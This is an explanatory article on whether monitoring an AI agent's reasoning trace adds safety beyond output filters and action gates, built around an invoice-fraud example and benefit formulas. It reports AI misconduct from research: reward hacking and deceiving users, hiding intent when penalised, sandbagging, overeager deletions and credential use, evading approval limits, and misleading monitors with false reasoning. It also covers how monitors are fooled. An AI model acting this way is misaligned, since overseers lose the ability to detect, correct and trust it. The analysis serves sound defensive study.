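# Do checks on an AI agent's reasoning add safety beyond output filtering, and what evidence would settle it?

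## What is a decision-time check, and how does it differ from an output filter?

A decision-time check is a safeguard that runs after an AI agent starts reasoning and before its action takes effect. An output filter reads the text an agent has produced and passes or blocks it. Developers often use both together, and some decision-time checks read the agent's reasoning as well as its proposed action. It is an open question whether reading the reasoning prevents any harm that simpler safeguards would have let through. The question is easy to confuse because developers use the word "guardrail" for checks that examine quite different things.

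### From request to effect

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools through which it can act. Where a chatbot would answer a question about unpaid invoices with text, an agent can open the ledger, find the invoices and pay them. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent by a loop of five operations: it perceives its surroundings, keeps track of the task, reasons and decides, acts, and adapts to what happened.

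They also divide such an agent into a model and a harness, the software around the model that selects what it reads, carries out its actions and stores the results. The model by itself produces only text. To pay an invoice, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool, the amount and the account. The harness then either sends the request to the bank or blocks it. The tool call is only a proposal until the harness acts on it, so a check meant to prevent the action has to run before then.

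A reasoning model works towards a decision in writing before it proposes anything. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists GPT-5 Thinking as one such model. The trace is in ordinary language, so a second model can read it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that this kind of monitoring had exposed models subverting tests in coding tasks and deceiving users. A check of the trace can use only what the model wrote down, which may leave out part of what drove the action.

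Suppose an employee asks a company's AI agent to pay every supplier invoice due today. The agent opens the mailbox and the ledger and works out in its reasoning trace which invoices are due. It writes a tool call for each payment, the harness sends the call to the bank, and the money moves. The agent then reports, "Payment sent." An output filter reads this report, which the agent writes only after the money has moved.

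### The checks along the path

Input filters act at the start. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes them as checks on what enters an agent: the user's request, tool results and stored memories. One of their targets is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the agent will follow them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes such a filter in its programming agent, Claude Code. A probe scans files, web pages and command results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

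In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the output filter is the last check before a response reaches the user. It can withhold a response that discloses confidential information or breaks company policy, even when an attack has already influenced the agent. Filters of this sort judge wording. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a family of text classifiers whose verdict on a command to erase an entire disk depends on the surrounding text and not on whether the deletion can be undone. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* counts tool calls as output too, so under its definition an output filter could also stop a payment. The narrower, text-only definition is more useful for comparing checks, because a filter on the words "Payment sent" has different information and powers from a check on the payment itself.

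A check on the payment itself is an action gate. It judges the proposed action before the harness carries it out, without reading the agent's reasoning. Some gates are fixed rules. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes rules that confirm a file exists and is writable before the agent changes it, or test a database entry against a constraint before saving it. A rule like this takes little compute, a reviewer can see why it blocked an action, and a false alarm wastes one step. But it establishes only that an action is valid and unambiguous, so it lets through valid commands that have harmful effects.

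Other gates use a model as the judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software strips out the agent's own prose and the tool results. Anthropic calls the classifier "reasoning-blind by design" and says the agent could otherwise talk it into a bad decision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans use auto mode by default from 14 August 2026.

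OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that rules on requests to act outside the sandbox, the closed-off area in which Codex can work without asking. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. The second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. *Think Before You Act* (2026) instead limits checks to hand-offs and calls that change something, such as a booking or a setting, because some mistakes are hard to undo.

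A reasoning check receives the agent's reasoning or plan before the agent acts. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), each guardrail receives the current plan along with the proposed tool call and its arguments, and can pass the call, block it or send back a correction. But a guardrail that receives the plan doesn't necessarily use it. These guardrails are lightweight rules, and the sample correction, a notice that a required parameter is missing, needs only the tool call.

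An activation probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, instead of the written trace. Because it is defined by what it reads, it can run at different stages. *NeuroFilter* (2026) uses activations to protect private data, and it runs as an input filter so that it can stop an attack before the agent spends computation on a reply. In principle, a designer could also run a probe while the model reasons.

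Each of these checks can judge only what passes through the point where it is installed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, and works out which of them each of eight system designs covers. Five routes, including a process that keeps running in the background after the tool call has returned, are covered only by a design that monitors the operating system's kernel. A kernel monitor observes nearly everything but does not record the content of messages, so it would register a connection to the bank without the account number. Much of this analysis is theoretical, as the test workload exercised only four of the 15 routes. Still, a gate on the payment tool adds little protection if the invoice agent can open its own connection to the bank.

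### A payment to a changed account

One of the invoices in the mailbox gives a new bank account for a supplier the company has paid for years. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice in its name, which is why accounts departments ring the supplier before paying. The agent writes in its reasoning trace that the bank details have changed since the last payment and that it would normally confirm this, but that it will go ahead because the deadline is near. Its tool call contains the supplier's name, the amount and the new account, and its output reads "Payment sent."

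| Check | What it reads | What it can do | Result for this invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request and the invoice, before the agent reads them | Remove or flag material | Probably passes, as the invoice contains no instructions to the agent |
| Output filter | "Payment sent." | Withhold the message | Passes |
| Action gate with access to the supplier register | Supplier, amount, account | Block the payment | Blocks, because the account does not match the register |
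| Reasoning check | The trace and the proposed payment | Flag, block or change the decision | Flags the unconfirmed change of bank details |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | Raise a score that other software can act on | Depends on what its designers trained it to detect |

No improvement to the output filter would help, because the output is true and harmless and the evidence is in the reasoning. A reasoning check can examine that evidence in plain English. So far, this example seems to clearly favor checking the reasoning.

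But the register gate catches the same payment with a database lookup, so a company that already has the gate gains nothing on this payment from a reasoning check. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, describes nearly the same rule for a purchasing agent, in which the software compares the vendor with an approved list before it creates a purchase order. Koch rates this rule as well suited to a check before execution because it is precise and the relevant facts are available in advance. A requirement that supplier rankings be fair is rated as poorly suited because it takes open-ended judgement. Koch supports these ratings with argument rather than experiment, but the argument fits the invoice case.

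If the facts were slightly different, the gate and a check of the trace could give different results. If the fraudster had first persuaded someone to update the register, the gate would find a match and allow the payment, while the trace might still mention the change. If the agent had never noticed the new account number, the trace wouldn't mention it and only the gate would flag the payment.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

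A check's catch rate is the share of the harmful cases it receives that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the same share for harmless cases. Judging a check requires both rates, because a check that flags everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless.

Anthropic reports both a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for the classifier in auto mode. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the false-alarm rate was 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. The miss rate is much less certain because the sample is so small, and the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

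What these rates mean in practice depends on the base rate, which is how often harmful cases occur among all cases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a gate on the invoice agent had Anthropic's two rates and that one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. Out of 100,000 payments, 100 would be fraudulent and the gate would stop 83 of them. It would also stop about 400 honest ones, 0.4% of the rest. Only about one alarm in six would be genuine. With catch rate $c$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$, the genuine share of alarms is

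$$\frac{cb}{cb + f(1-b)}$$

If fraud were ten times rarer, the same gate with both rates unchanged would give about 48 false alarms for each real one. A check can therefore look excellent on a test set where half the cases are harmful and still exhaust the people who handle its alarms in deployment.

### GRACE: a check built into the decision

The checks described so far are added to an agent without changing how it decides. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) is a governance layer that changes the decision process itself. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues argue that most agents use a single opaque step to work out both what would achieve the goal and what is permissible. GRACE assigns these two tasks to separate modules.

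The moral module first applies explicit rules to the situation to produce a list of permitted types of action. Each rule identifies a kind of fact as a reason for a kind of action, and a ranking resolves conflicts between rules. The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, then picks a concrete action that serves the goal and fits the list. Finally, the guard checks that action against the list and either allows it or rejects it, in which case the decision-making module may have to choose again. A moral advisor outside the system, such as a user or an expert committee, corrects the rules when a case goes wrong.

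Jahn and colleagues describe a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-ranking rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the only type of action on the list is protecting it, and the assistant does nothing useful. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the moral module adds a rule to report such risks, which outranks the privacy rule. If the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with the rule about wishes and the ranking does not settle which prevails, so the decision-making module must choose. If it proposes to report the risk by telephone, the guard examines the number and might reject the call if it is not to an emergency line.

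That last step closely resembles comparing an account with a supplier register. The guard receives the proposed action, the permitted types of action and observations of the situation, but no reasoning trace, so it is an action gate. The unusual part of GRACE comes earlier, when the moral module narrows the agent's options. For the invoice agent, one rule could make a due invoice a reason to pay, and a higher-ranking rule could make changed bank details a reason to confirm with the supplier first. If the moral module registered the change, immediate payment would not be permitted, however near the deadline.

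We don't yet know how well any of this works. Two proof-of-concept implementations exist, but Jahn and colleagues leave measuring reliability and lost performance to future work, so the larger claims for governance layers have not yet been tested.

### Four differences in one comparison

A comparison between a reasoning check and an output filter usually involves four differences at once: when the check runs, what information it receives, how it can intervene, and how much computation it uses.

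Timing alone could determine the outcome in the invoice case. The output filter reads "Payment sent" only after the money has gone, while any competent check that ran earlier would have had a chance to stop the payment. A check can also run throughout a task, not only before or after an action. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole run as it develops, so it can evaluate a series of steps, whereas many gates evaluate one call at a time.

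Giving a check more information does not always improve it. Anthropic's classifier performed worse on the test set of overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results, and Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing influenced its verdicts. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic still regards monitoring the reasoning as a complement, for cases where an agent's actions look harmless but its reasoning trace reveals harmful intent. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, and they list chain-of-thought monitoring among the methods needed for that.

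Checks differ just as widely in how they can intervene. *StepGuard* (2026) blocks an unsafe call and has the agent revise it. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) can let a call run, ask a human or refuse. Koch adds delaying or reshaping an action. In auto mode, the agent may try another approach after a refusal, but three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in a human. Two checks with the same catch rate can prevent very different amounts of harm if one stops a payment and the other only logs it.

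Computation is the least visible of the four. A register lookup uses almost none, but a model that reads a long trace and reasons about it may use a lot. Auto mode runs a quick yes-or-no stage, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. By Anthropic's figures, the slower stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Both stages read the same material before the same action, so the change came from the second check and the instruction to reason carefully.

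If a company adds a reasoning check and its fraud losses fall, any of the four could be responsible, alone or in combination. The register gate runs before the payment and can block it with just a lookup, without reading the agent's reasoning.

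## Why might checking the reasoning catch what an output filter misses?

The register gate can stop the invoice payment because someone at the company knew in advance which fact to compare. The case for reading an agent's reasoning is that it might catch harms for which nobody has prepared such a comparison. A reasoning check helps with these harms only if four things are true: the harmful act looks harmless in the agent's output and tool calls, the trace contains evidence of the harm, a monitor recognises that evidence, and it does so in time to stop the act. Most of the disagreement is about whether the trace contains the evidence and how a monitor interprets it.

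### Harms that the action does not show

Some acts are harmful only because of why they are done. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The transfer may look like any other the company makes, but the sentence shows that the instruction came from a web page, and so quite possibly from an attacker. An output filter that reads only "Payment sent" would miss this.

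Such cases are easy to overcount, because actions that seem to differ only in purpose often differ in circumstance too. For example, a programming agent's "push" command, which uploads code, can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the code goes to the team's private repository or a public one. Anthropic addressed this in Claude Code by having its action gate, which doesn't read the agent's reasoning, look up the destination.

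Long tasks give a better argument for checking the trace. OpenAI noted in its 2025 work on misbehavior that a bug an agent has planted in 10,000 lines of new code may be very difficult to find from the code alone, and much easier to find if the agent has also written "Let's hack". Similarly, if payments above £10,000 need a manager's approval, an invoice agent could settle a doubtful £27,000 invoice in three payments of £9,000. Each payment is under the limit, but the trace may contain a line about avoiding the approval step. A gate that kept a running total for each supplier would also catch this, but only if somebody had thought of the trick beforehand. A monitor that reads the trace for signs of evasion doesn't need a separate rule for every scheme, which is probably the best reason to use one.

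Reading a plan also gives earlier warning. The running total would pass the limit only at the second payment, after the first £9,000 had left, whereas a check on the plan could stop all three payments. For a single destructive command, though, an action gate is early enough. We should check irreversible acts beforehand, but that alone doesn't require reading the trace. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The gate flagged the commands before they ran.

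### Necessity and propensity

Whether the evidence reaches the trace depends on why a model writes its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons. There are some tasks a model can't complete without writing out its intermediate steps, which they call the necessity to think out loud. On other tasks it could manage without the steps but tends to write them anyway, which they call a propensity. Monitoring is much more reliable where there is necessity, because a model that must write down a plan in order to carry it out can't simply leave the plan out of its trace. A propensity could fade with further training, or when the model has information that a monitor is reading the trace.

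Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which split text into small units called tokens and pass each one up through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads it in again. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. They break a model's computation into elementary operations on at most two values, and mark the points that people can read, such as tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points, when the computation is arranged to make that path as short as possible. For a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and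 one output, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 steps, so the depth is at most 9. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the upper bound is

$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 4,490, and doubling the text adds only eight steps. A recurrent network, which passes hidden information directly from one token to the next, behaves very differently. Its bound grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so it could in principle carry out a very long chain of reasoning without writing any of it down.

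These bounds limit how long a hidden chain of steps can be, but they don't measure what a model can accomplish within that length. A plan to split an invoice would probably fit easily within 4,490 operations.

Model architecture is changing as well. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reported that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, runs data through the same block of layers several times without writing anything between passes. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Its version of the depth measure counts tokens as readable only if the model learned them from material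 that people can understand and nobody has since repurposed them to carry other kinds of data. Depth in this sense has grown slowly across models with public weights, but designs that carry hidden states through an entire text could increase it greatly.

A model's need to write out its reasoning can also shrink while its depth barely changes. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics with no written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate the figure. Still, so large an increase suggests that architecture alone is a poor guide to what a model has to write down.

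Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning. They think acts that take planning and concealment, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems, likely do. Sending one payment to the wrong account may not, since it takes only a single tool call.

### What the trace can leave out

The invoice agent could make that call without writing any reasoning first, and much ordinary misconduct involves no incriminating reasoning. Anthropic describes overeager agents that use a credential they happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way, and observes that they do so without hostile reasoning. The trace looks like ordinary problem-solving. A monitor might still notice a false assumption in it, such as that a shared folder belongs to the agent, but it would have to check the assumption against the facts, and a gate could do that too.

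Newer models may also write down less useful reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's traces were shorter and less informative than Sol's, and sometimes empty. It suggests that Astra has a "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". In its tests, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may lie mostly in misconduct that needs no written reasoning. That is fairly reassuring about elaborate sabotage, but much less so about payments, deletions and emails. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote in a post reported by The Stack that the trend left him "deeply worried" and that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

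A trace can be detailed and fluent but still omit the cause of a decision. In one of OpenAI's tests with health questions, a controlled change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the trace looked independent of the change. Similarly, the invoice agent might pay because of the words "FINAL NOTICE" at the top of the page, but mention only the company's policy of paying on time in its trace.

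The trace may even contain an argument that misleads the monitor. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers took 800 records of agents doing tasks on websites and rewrote the reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one record, the user wanted a stay from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. A model acting as judge correctly marked the task a failure. When the researchers changed the reasoning to claim that the system had confirmed the correct date, the same judge marked it a success, although the record still contained the wrong click. With invented progress of this kind, two of the judges accepted failed tasks more often, by 20 to 30 percentage points. Explicitly warning one of them, GPT-4o, not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from 27 points to 18.

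These judges were scoring completed tasks, and the researchers wrote the false claims, so the experiment measures how far a false trace can mislead a judge but not how often agents produce one. Training can make agents more likely to do so. When OpenAI penalised a model during training for traces that revealed cheating, the model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

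As a precaution, a reasoning check could be allowed to add alarms but never to cancel a block from an action gate. An excuse could still hide misconduct from the reasoning check, but it couldn't release a payment that the register gate had blocked.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Traces that omit causes and contain excuses may still be useful evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two properties in its title. A reasoning step is faithful when its content reflects the internal computation that produces the output. A behaviour is monitorable, for a given class of monitors, when a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a baseline on new cases.

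A monitor needs evidence of misconduct, which is less than a full explanation of it. If $E$ is some statement in the trace, its weight as evidence is

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{harmful})}{P(E \mid \text{harmless})}$$

and nothing in this ratio requires $E$ to describe the real cause of the act. The invoice agent wrote that it would skip the usual confirmation because the deadline was near. Perhaps the deadline had no influence and the agent would have skipped it anyway. The explanation would then be unfaithful, but the trace would still mention an unconfirmed change of bank details, and that is enough to hold the payment. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) likewise treats the evidence in a trace as a separate matter from its faithfulness.

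However, checking the reasoning is better at revealing harm than at ruling it out. Suppose that one run in 100 is harmful, that half of the harmful runs contain an incriminating statement, and that no harmless run does. Finding such a statement then establishes misconduct, but finding none only lowers the chance of harm from 1% to about 0.5%. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't need to think out loud, monitoring can detect some misbehavior without giving strong evidence of safety.

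A faithful trace can also mislead a monitor into judging a response safe if training has distorted how the model reasons about its own conduct. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studies this problem, known as motivated reasoning.

Sometimes the material is too hard for the monitor. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some program code, another model's security analysis of it with the full trace, and the reference answer. For the main model they studied, the jury's verdict matched the human one 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. In C, a null character marks the end of a text, so the function that measures the text and those that copy it all stop at the same place, and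 the overflow the model described cannot happen.

Their other study gives less support for checking the reasoning. A monitor correctly identified which answers a model had changed after receiving a hint attributed to an authority, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. The test therefore gave no evidence that the trace had helped the monitor.

### Could a complete action gate make the trace unnecessary?

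An engineer might grant all of this and still see no point in reading the trace. Reasoning does no damage until an agent acts on it, so a company could put its whole effort into the gate. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a gate of this kind, which stands between the agent and everything it can affect. The software carries out an action only with a signed approval, and if the gate breaks down the answer is no. The argument against reading the trace then has three premises:

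1. An agent causes harm only through its actions.
2. Every action passes through the gate.
3. The gate can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

If all three hold, a reasoning check has nothing left to catch. But Fatmi's guarantees concern coverage, and a gate that covers every action can still judge some of them wrongly. In a prototype on a single machine, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly got past the gate. Overall, Fatmi still counted about seven unapproved executions in every 10,000 attempts, and attributes them to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced. The design explicitly excludes judging whether the intent behind an approved action was right.

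Full coverage is hard in practice, as the 15 routes listed by Toyoda and colleagues show, but it is an engineering problem. Complete judgement is harder to achieve. For the invoice agent, the argument holds if the payment tool is the only route to the bank, the register is accurate, and the only harm considered is a payment to an account that isn't on it. A well-run accounts department could meet those conditions. If a fraudster gets the register altered, the company can add a rule that holds any payment to a recently changed account until somebody has phoned the supplier, which makes the gate complete again for that fraud. People can add such rules for other harms once they know about them. The gate is therefore complete only for harms that somebody has foreseen, and a reasoning check would have to catch unforeseen ones to add safety.

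Reading the trace won't catch everything that an output filter misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its gate had correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. The trace contains only the agent's interpretation of what the user wanted, which may be a claim that the user had implicitly approved, so asking the user would help more.

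In some cases no rule on actions could separate good from bad. Fatmi's gate computes its decision $d$ from the action $A$, the policy $P$ and the state of the system $S$,

$$d = g(A, P, S)$$

so identical inputs always produce the same verdict. Suppose a developer tests two models for dangerous capabilities, and both submit the same wrong answers. One model cannot solve the problems. The other can, but fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The gate receives the same $A$, $P$ and $S$ both times, so every possible rule $g$ treats the two models alike. A gate that also read the models' internal activity might separate them, but it would no longer be judging actions alone. OpenAI, which expects highly destructive acts to be incriminating enough without the trace, gives sandbagging as its example of misconduct that a monitor of actions could not identify conclusively.

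Wrong answers on a test hurt nobody directly, but developers use such tests to decide how strict their safeguards need to be. A false result could therefore lead them to weaken the output filter that would otherwise be there when the model later attempts something dangerous. Developers could compare the model's scores across many tests and look for drops that occur only when the stakes are high, but they would find little if the model failed consistently. A single sentence in the reasoning trace might settle the matter, if the model wrote there that it was underperforming. However, when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and to conceal it, monitors that read its reasoning missed most of the cases.

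## How is the added benefit of a second check measured?

The added benefit of a check is the harm that occurs under the existing safeguards minus the harm when the check runs alongside them. A company that has an output filter and is considering a reasoning check therefore needs to know how the reasoning check performs on the harmful cases the filter misses. Its performance on harmful cases in general is easier to measure, but can be a very poor guide to its performance on those cases.

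### From the definition to a formula

Write $H_B$ for the harm that occurs under the baseline and $H_{B+C}$ for the harm that occurs when check $C$ runs as well. The added benefit is $H_B - H_{B+C}$, before any costs. Suppose for now that a flag always stops the act, and that the agent behaves in the same way whether or not the new check is running. The harmful acts that get past the baseline are then the same acts in both cases, and the new check removes the ones it flags. So

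$$H_B - H_{B+C} = H_B \times c_{\text{missed}}$$

where $c_{\text{missed}}$ is the new check's catch rate on the harm that the baseline misses. Cases that the baseline already stops appear nowhere in the formula. A check could recognise every one of them and still prevent nothing.

A check's added benefit therefore depends on the safeguards already in place. The same reasoning check might prevent a lot of fraud at a company with no other safeguards and almost none at a company with a good register gate, because $H_B$ and the cases that make it up differ between the two companies.

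### One hundred fraudulent payments

In the earlier version of the invoice case, the output filter read "Payment sent" after the money had gone. To remove that difference in timing, suppose the agent writes a summary of each payment and the harness holds the money until an output filter has passed the summary. In this invented example, 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. The filter catches 80 of them, and a reasoning check used by itself also catches 80.

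Twenty fraudulent payments get past the filter. The reasoning check catches 80% of them, or 16, if its misses are independent of the filter's. But the two checks may mostly catch the same payments. If the filter also catches 76 of the 80 payments the reasoning check catches, the reasoning check adds only four.

| Fraudulent payments | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both checks | 64 | 76 |
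| Caught by the filter only | 16 | 4 |
| Caught by the reasoning check only | 16 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 4 | 16 |

The reasoning check has a catch rate of 80% in both columns, yet it prevents four times as much fraud in the first. More extreme cases are possible. The two checks could catch exactly the same 80 payments, in which case the second adds nothing, or the second could catch all 20 that the first misses. If the baseline has catch rate $c_B$ and the new check has catch rate $c_C$, the share of harmful cases that only the new check catches can lie anywhere from

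$$\max(0,\; c_C - c_B) \quad\text{to}\quad \min(c_C,\; 1 - c_B)$$

For this company the range is 0 to 20 payments, so the 80% figure doesn't show whether the reasoning check is useful there. Nor is a check's overall catch rate a reliable way to rank it against another. A weaker check that caught 50 of the 100 frauds, but 14 of the filter's 20 misses, would be more useful to the company than the overlapping check that caught 80. Any score for a single monitor has this limitation, including the g-mean² score in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues.

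Two checks can overlap even if they don't share a model or a flaw. Suppose 75 of the 100 frauds are crude, and both checks always catch them. The other 25 are skilful, and each check independently has a one-in-five chance of catching each of them. Each check then catches 80 frauds on average. But the 20 that the filter misses are all skilful, so the reasoning check catches only four of them. It would catch 16 only if the frauds that the filter misses were no harder than average for the reasoning check.

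That could be true. A trace contains different evidence from a payment summary, and the agent might write in its trace that the bank details have changed even when a fraud's summary looks flawless. If the two checks tended to miss different frauds, the reasoning check could even catch more than 16. This is the main argument for adding a check that reads something new, and only its results on the frauds the filter missed can confirm it.

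OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", so that if one fails, others help to prevent or limit the harm. The second column of the table is consistent with that description, since the second layer stops four payments. But that column also has 16 shared failures, which can occur even when checks look independent, and counting layers doesn't distinguish it from the other column.

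### False alarms per extra catch

If the reasoning check has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly stops 999 of the 99,900 honest payments. That is about 62 false alarms for each extra fraud caught if the two checks' misses are independent, and about 250 if they overlap. Dividing the 999 by the 80 frauds the check would catch if used alone gives about 12, which understates the false alarms per extra catch by a factor of five to twenty.

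The base rate explains part of this. The filter has already removed most of the fraud, so the reasoning check has to find the remaining 20 fraudulent payments among nearly as many honest ones as before. A better filter would leave even fewer fraudulent payments, making them harder for any later check to find.

As with the 80, the 999 should exclude any honest payments that the filter already stops, because the reasoning check isn't responsible for those interruptions. A check that catches much of the same fraud as the filter is less useful, but it may also stop many of the same honest payments and so add fewer false alarms.

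### When a flag does not stop the harm

The formula assumed that a flagged payment doesn't go out. If a flag stops the harm only some of the time, the formula needs another factor:

$$H_B \times c_{\text{missed}} \times s$$

Here $s$ is the share of the flagged harm that the flag prevents. If a check only writes to a log, $s$ is zero for the act it logs, although the log may help someone prevent the next one.

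A second check can lose much of its benefit when its alerts depend on people. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts to human responders operate only in working hours and are switched off for internal Codex traffic. A forty-hour week covers less than a quarter of all hours. If the invoice agent worked day and night, and an accountant had to read each alert before the money moved, 16 flags would stop about four payments, and the company would lose as much from the limited hours as it would have lost from overlapping misses.

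How quickly an agent has to be stopped depends on the harm. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room, which can halt jobs across its research systems, takes up to 35 seconds to cut off a model's output after receiving the instruction. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. A 35-second delay hardly matters when an agent spends hours working its way into another company's network. But a payment takes less time than that, and halting the agent afterwards wouldn't bring the money back, so the invoice company needs a check that holds each payment until the check is finished.

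A check's benefit also depends on the share of cases it reviews. For part of its internal traffic, Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample, according to Diario TI. Even a monitor that caught every harmful case it read would catch only about one in 500 of the harmful cases in that traffic. The review also happens after the event, so it is mainly useful for revealing patterns.

### When the agent reacts

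The other assumption was that the agent behaves the same way with and without the new check, but a refusal often changes what the agent does next. If the invoice agent responded to a refusal by splitting the invoice into smaller payments that neither check flagged, the formula would count a prevented fraud even though the money was still paid. If the agent instead asked someone to phone the supplier, the refusal would have done more good than the formula counts.

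Training can produce slower changes. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for incriminating reasoning learned to hide its intent, so $c_{\text{missed}}$ can fall after it has been measured. OpenAI now tries to avoid creating that incentive. When its monitor flags an episode in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the episode in the training data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The model then gains nothing by hiding its intent, at least from that monitor. The precaution doesn't affect fraudsters, who will presumably notice which invoices get paid and adjust the next ones.

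A check might also deter harmful acts. If an agent attempted fewer of them because it knew about the reasoning check, the check could prevent a lot of harm without flagging anything, and the formula would give it an added benefit of zero. The formula is a shortcut that works only if the check doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The definition accounts for deterrence because it compares total harm with and without the check.

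Behaviour observed in tests may not carry over to real use either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But a test could show more or less harm than occurs in real use, and so overestimate or underestimate how much harm a check could prevent.

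### Harm that nobody recorded

The invoice example assumes the company knows that 20 frauds got past its filter. In practice, $H_B$ is the hardest quantity in the formula to measure because it counts only cases the safeguards didn't flag. OpenAI lists several obstacles in its own monitoring: monitors miss misbehavior, blocking an action hides what the model would have done without the block, and finding rare failures can require long observation.

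One remedy is to inspect a random sample of what a check has passed. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) begins with activation probes, and NDTV Profit reports that a random 5% of the activity these probes pass still goes to further review. Each missed case found in the sample represents about 20 in the whole. The estimate is rough when harm is rare. A 5% sample of the payments the filter passed would contain one of the 20 frauds on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The reviewer may also overlook a fraud in the sample, so the method tends to underestimate what the first check misses.

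### A stricter filter at the same price

Even 16 extra catches wouldn't settle the question, because the company could have spent the same money on the filter. A typical classifier scores each case and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest payments. Comparing the filter plus the reasoning check with the filter at its old threshold is therefore unfair, because the combination is allowed 999 more false alarms.

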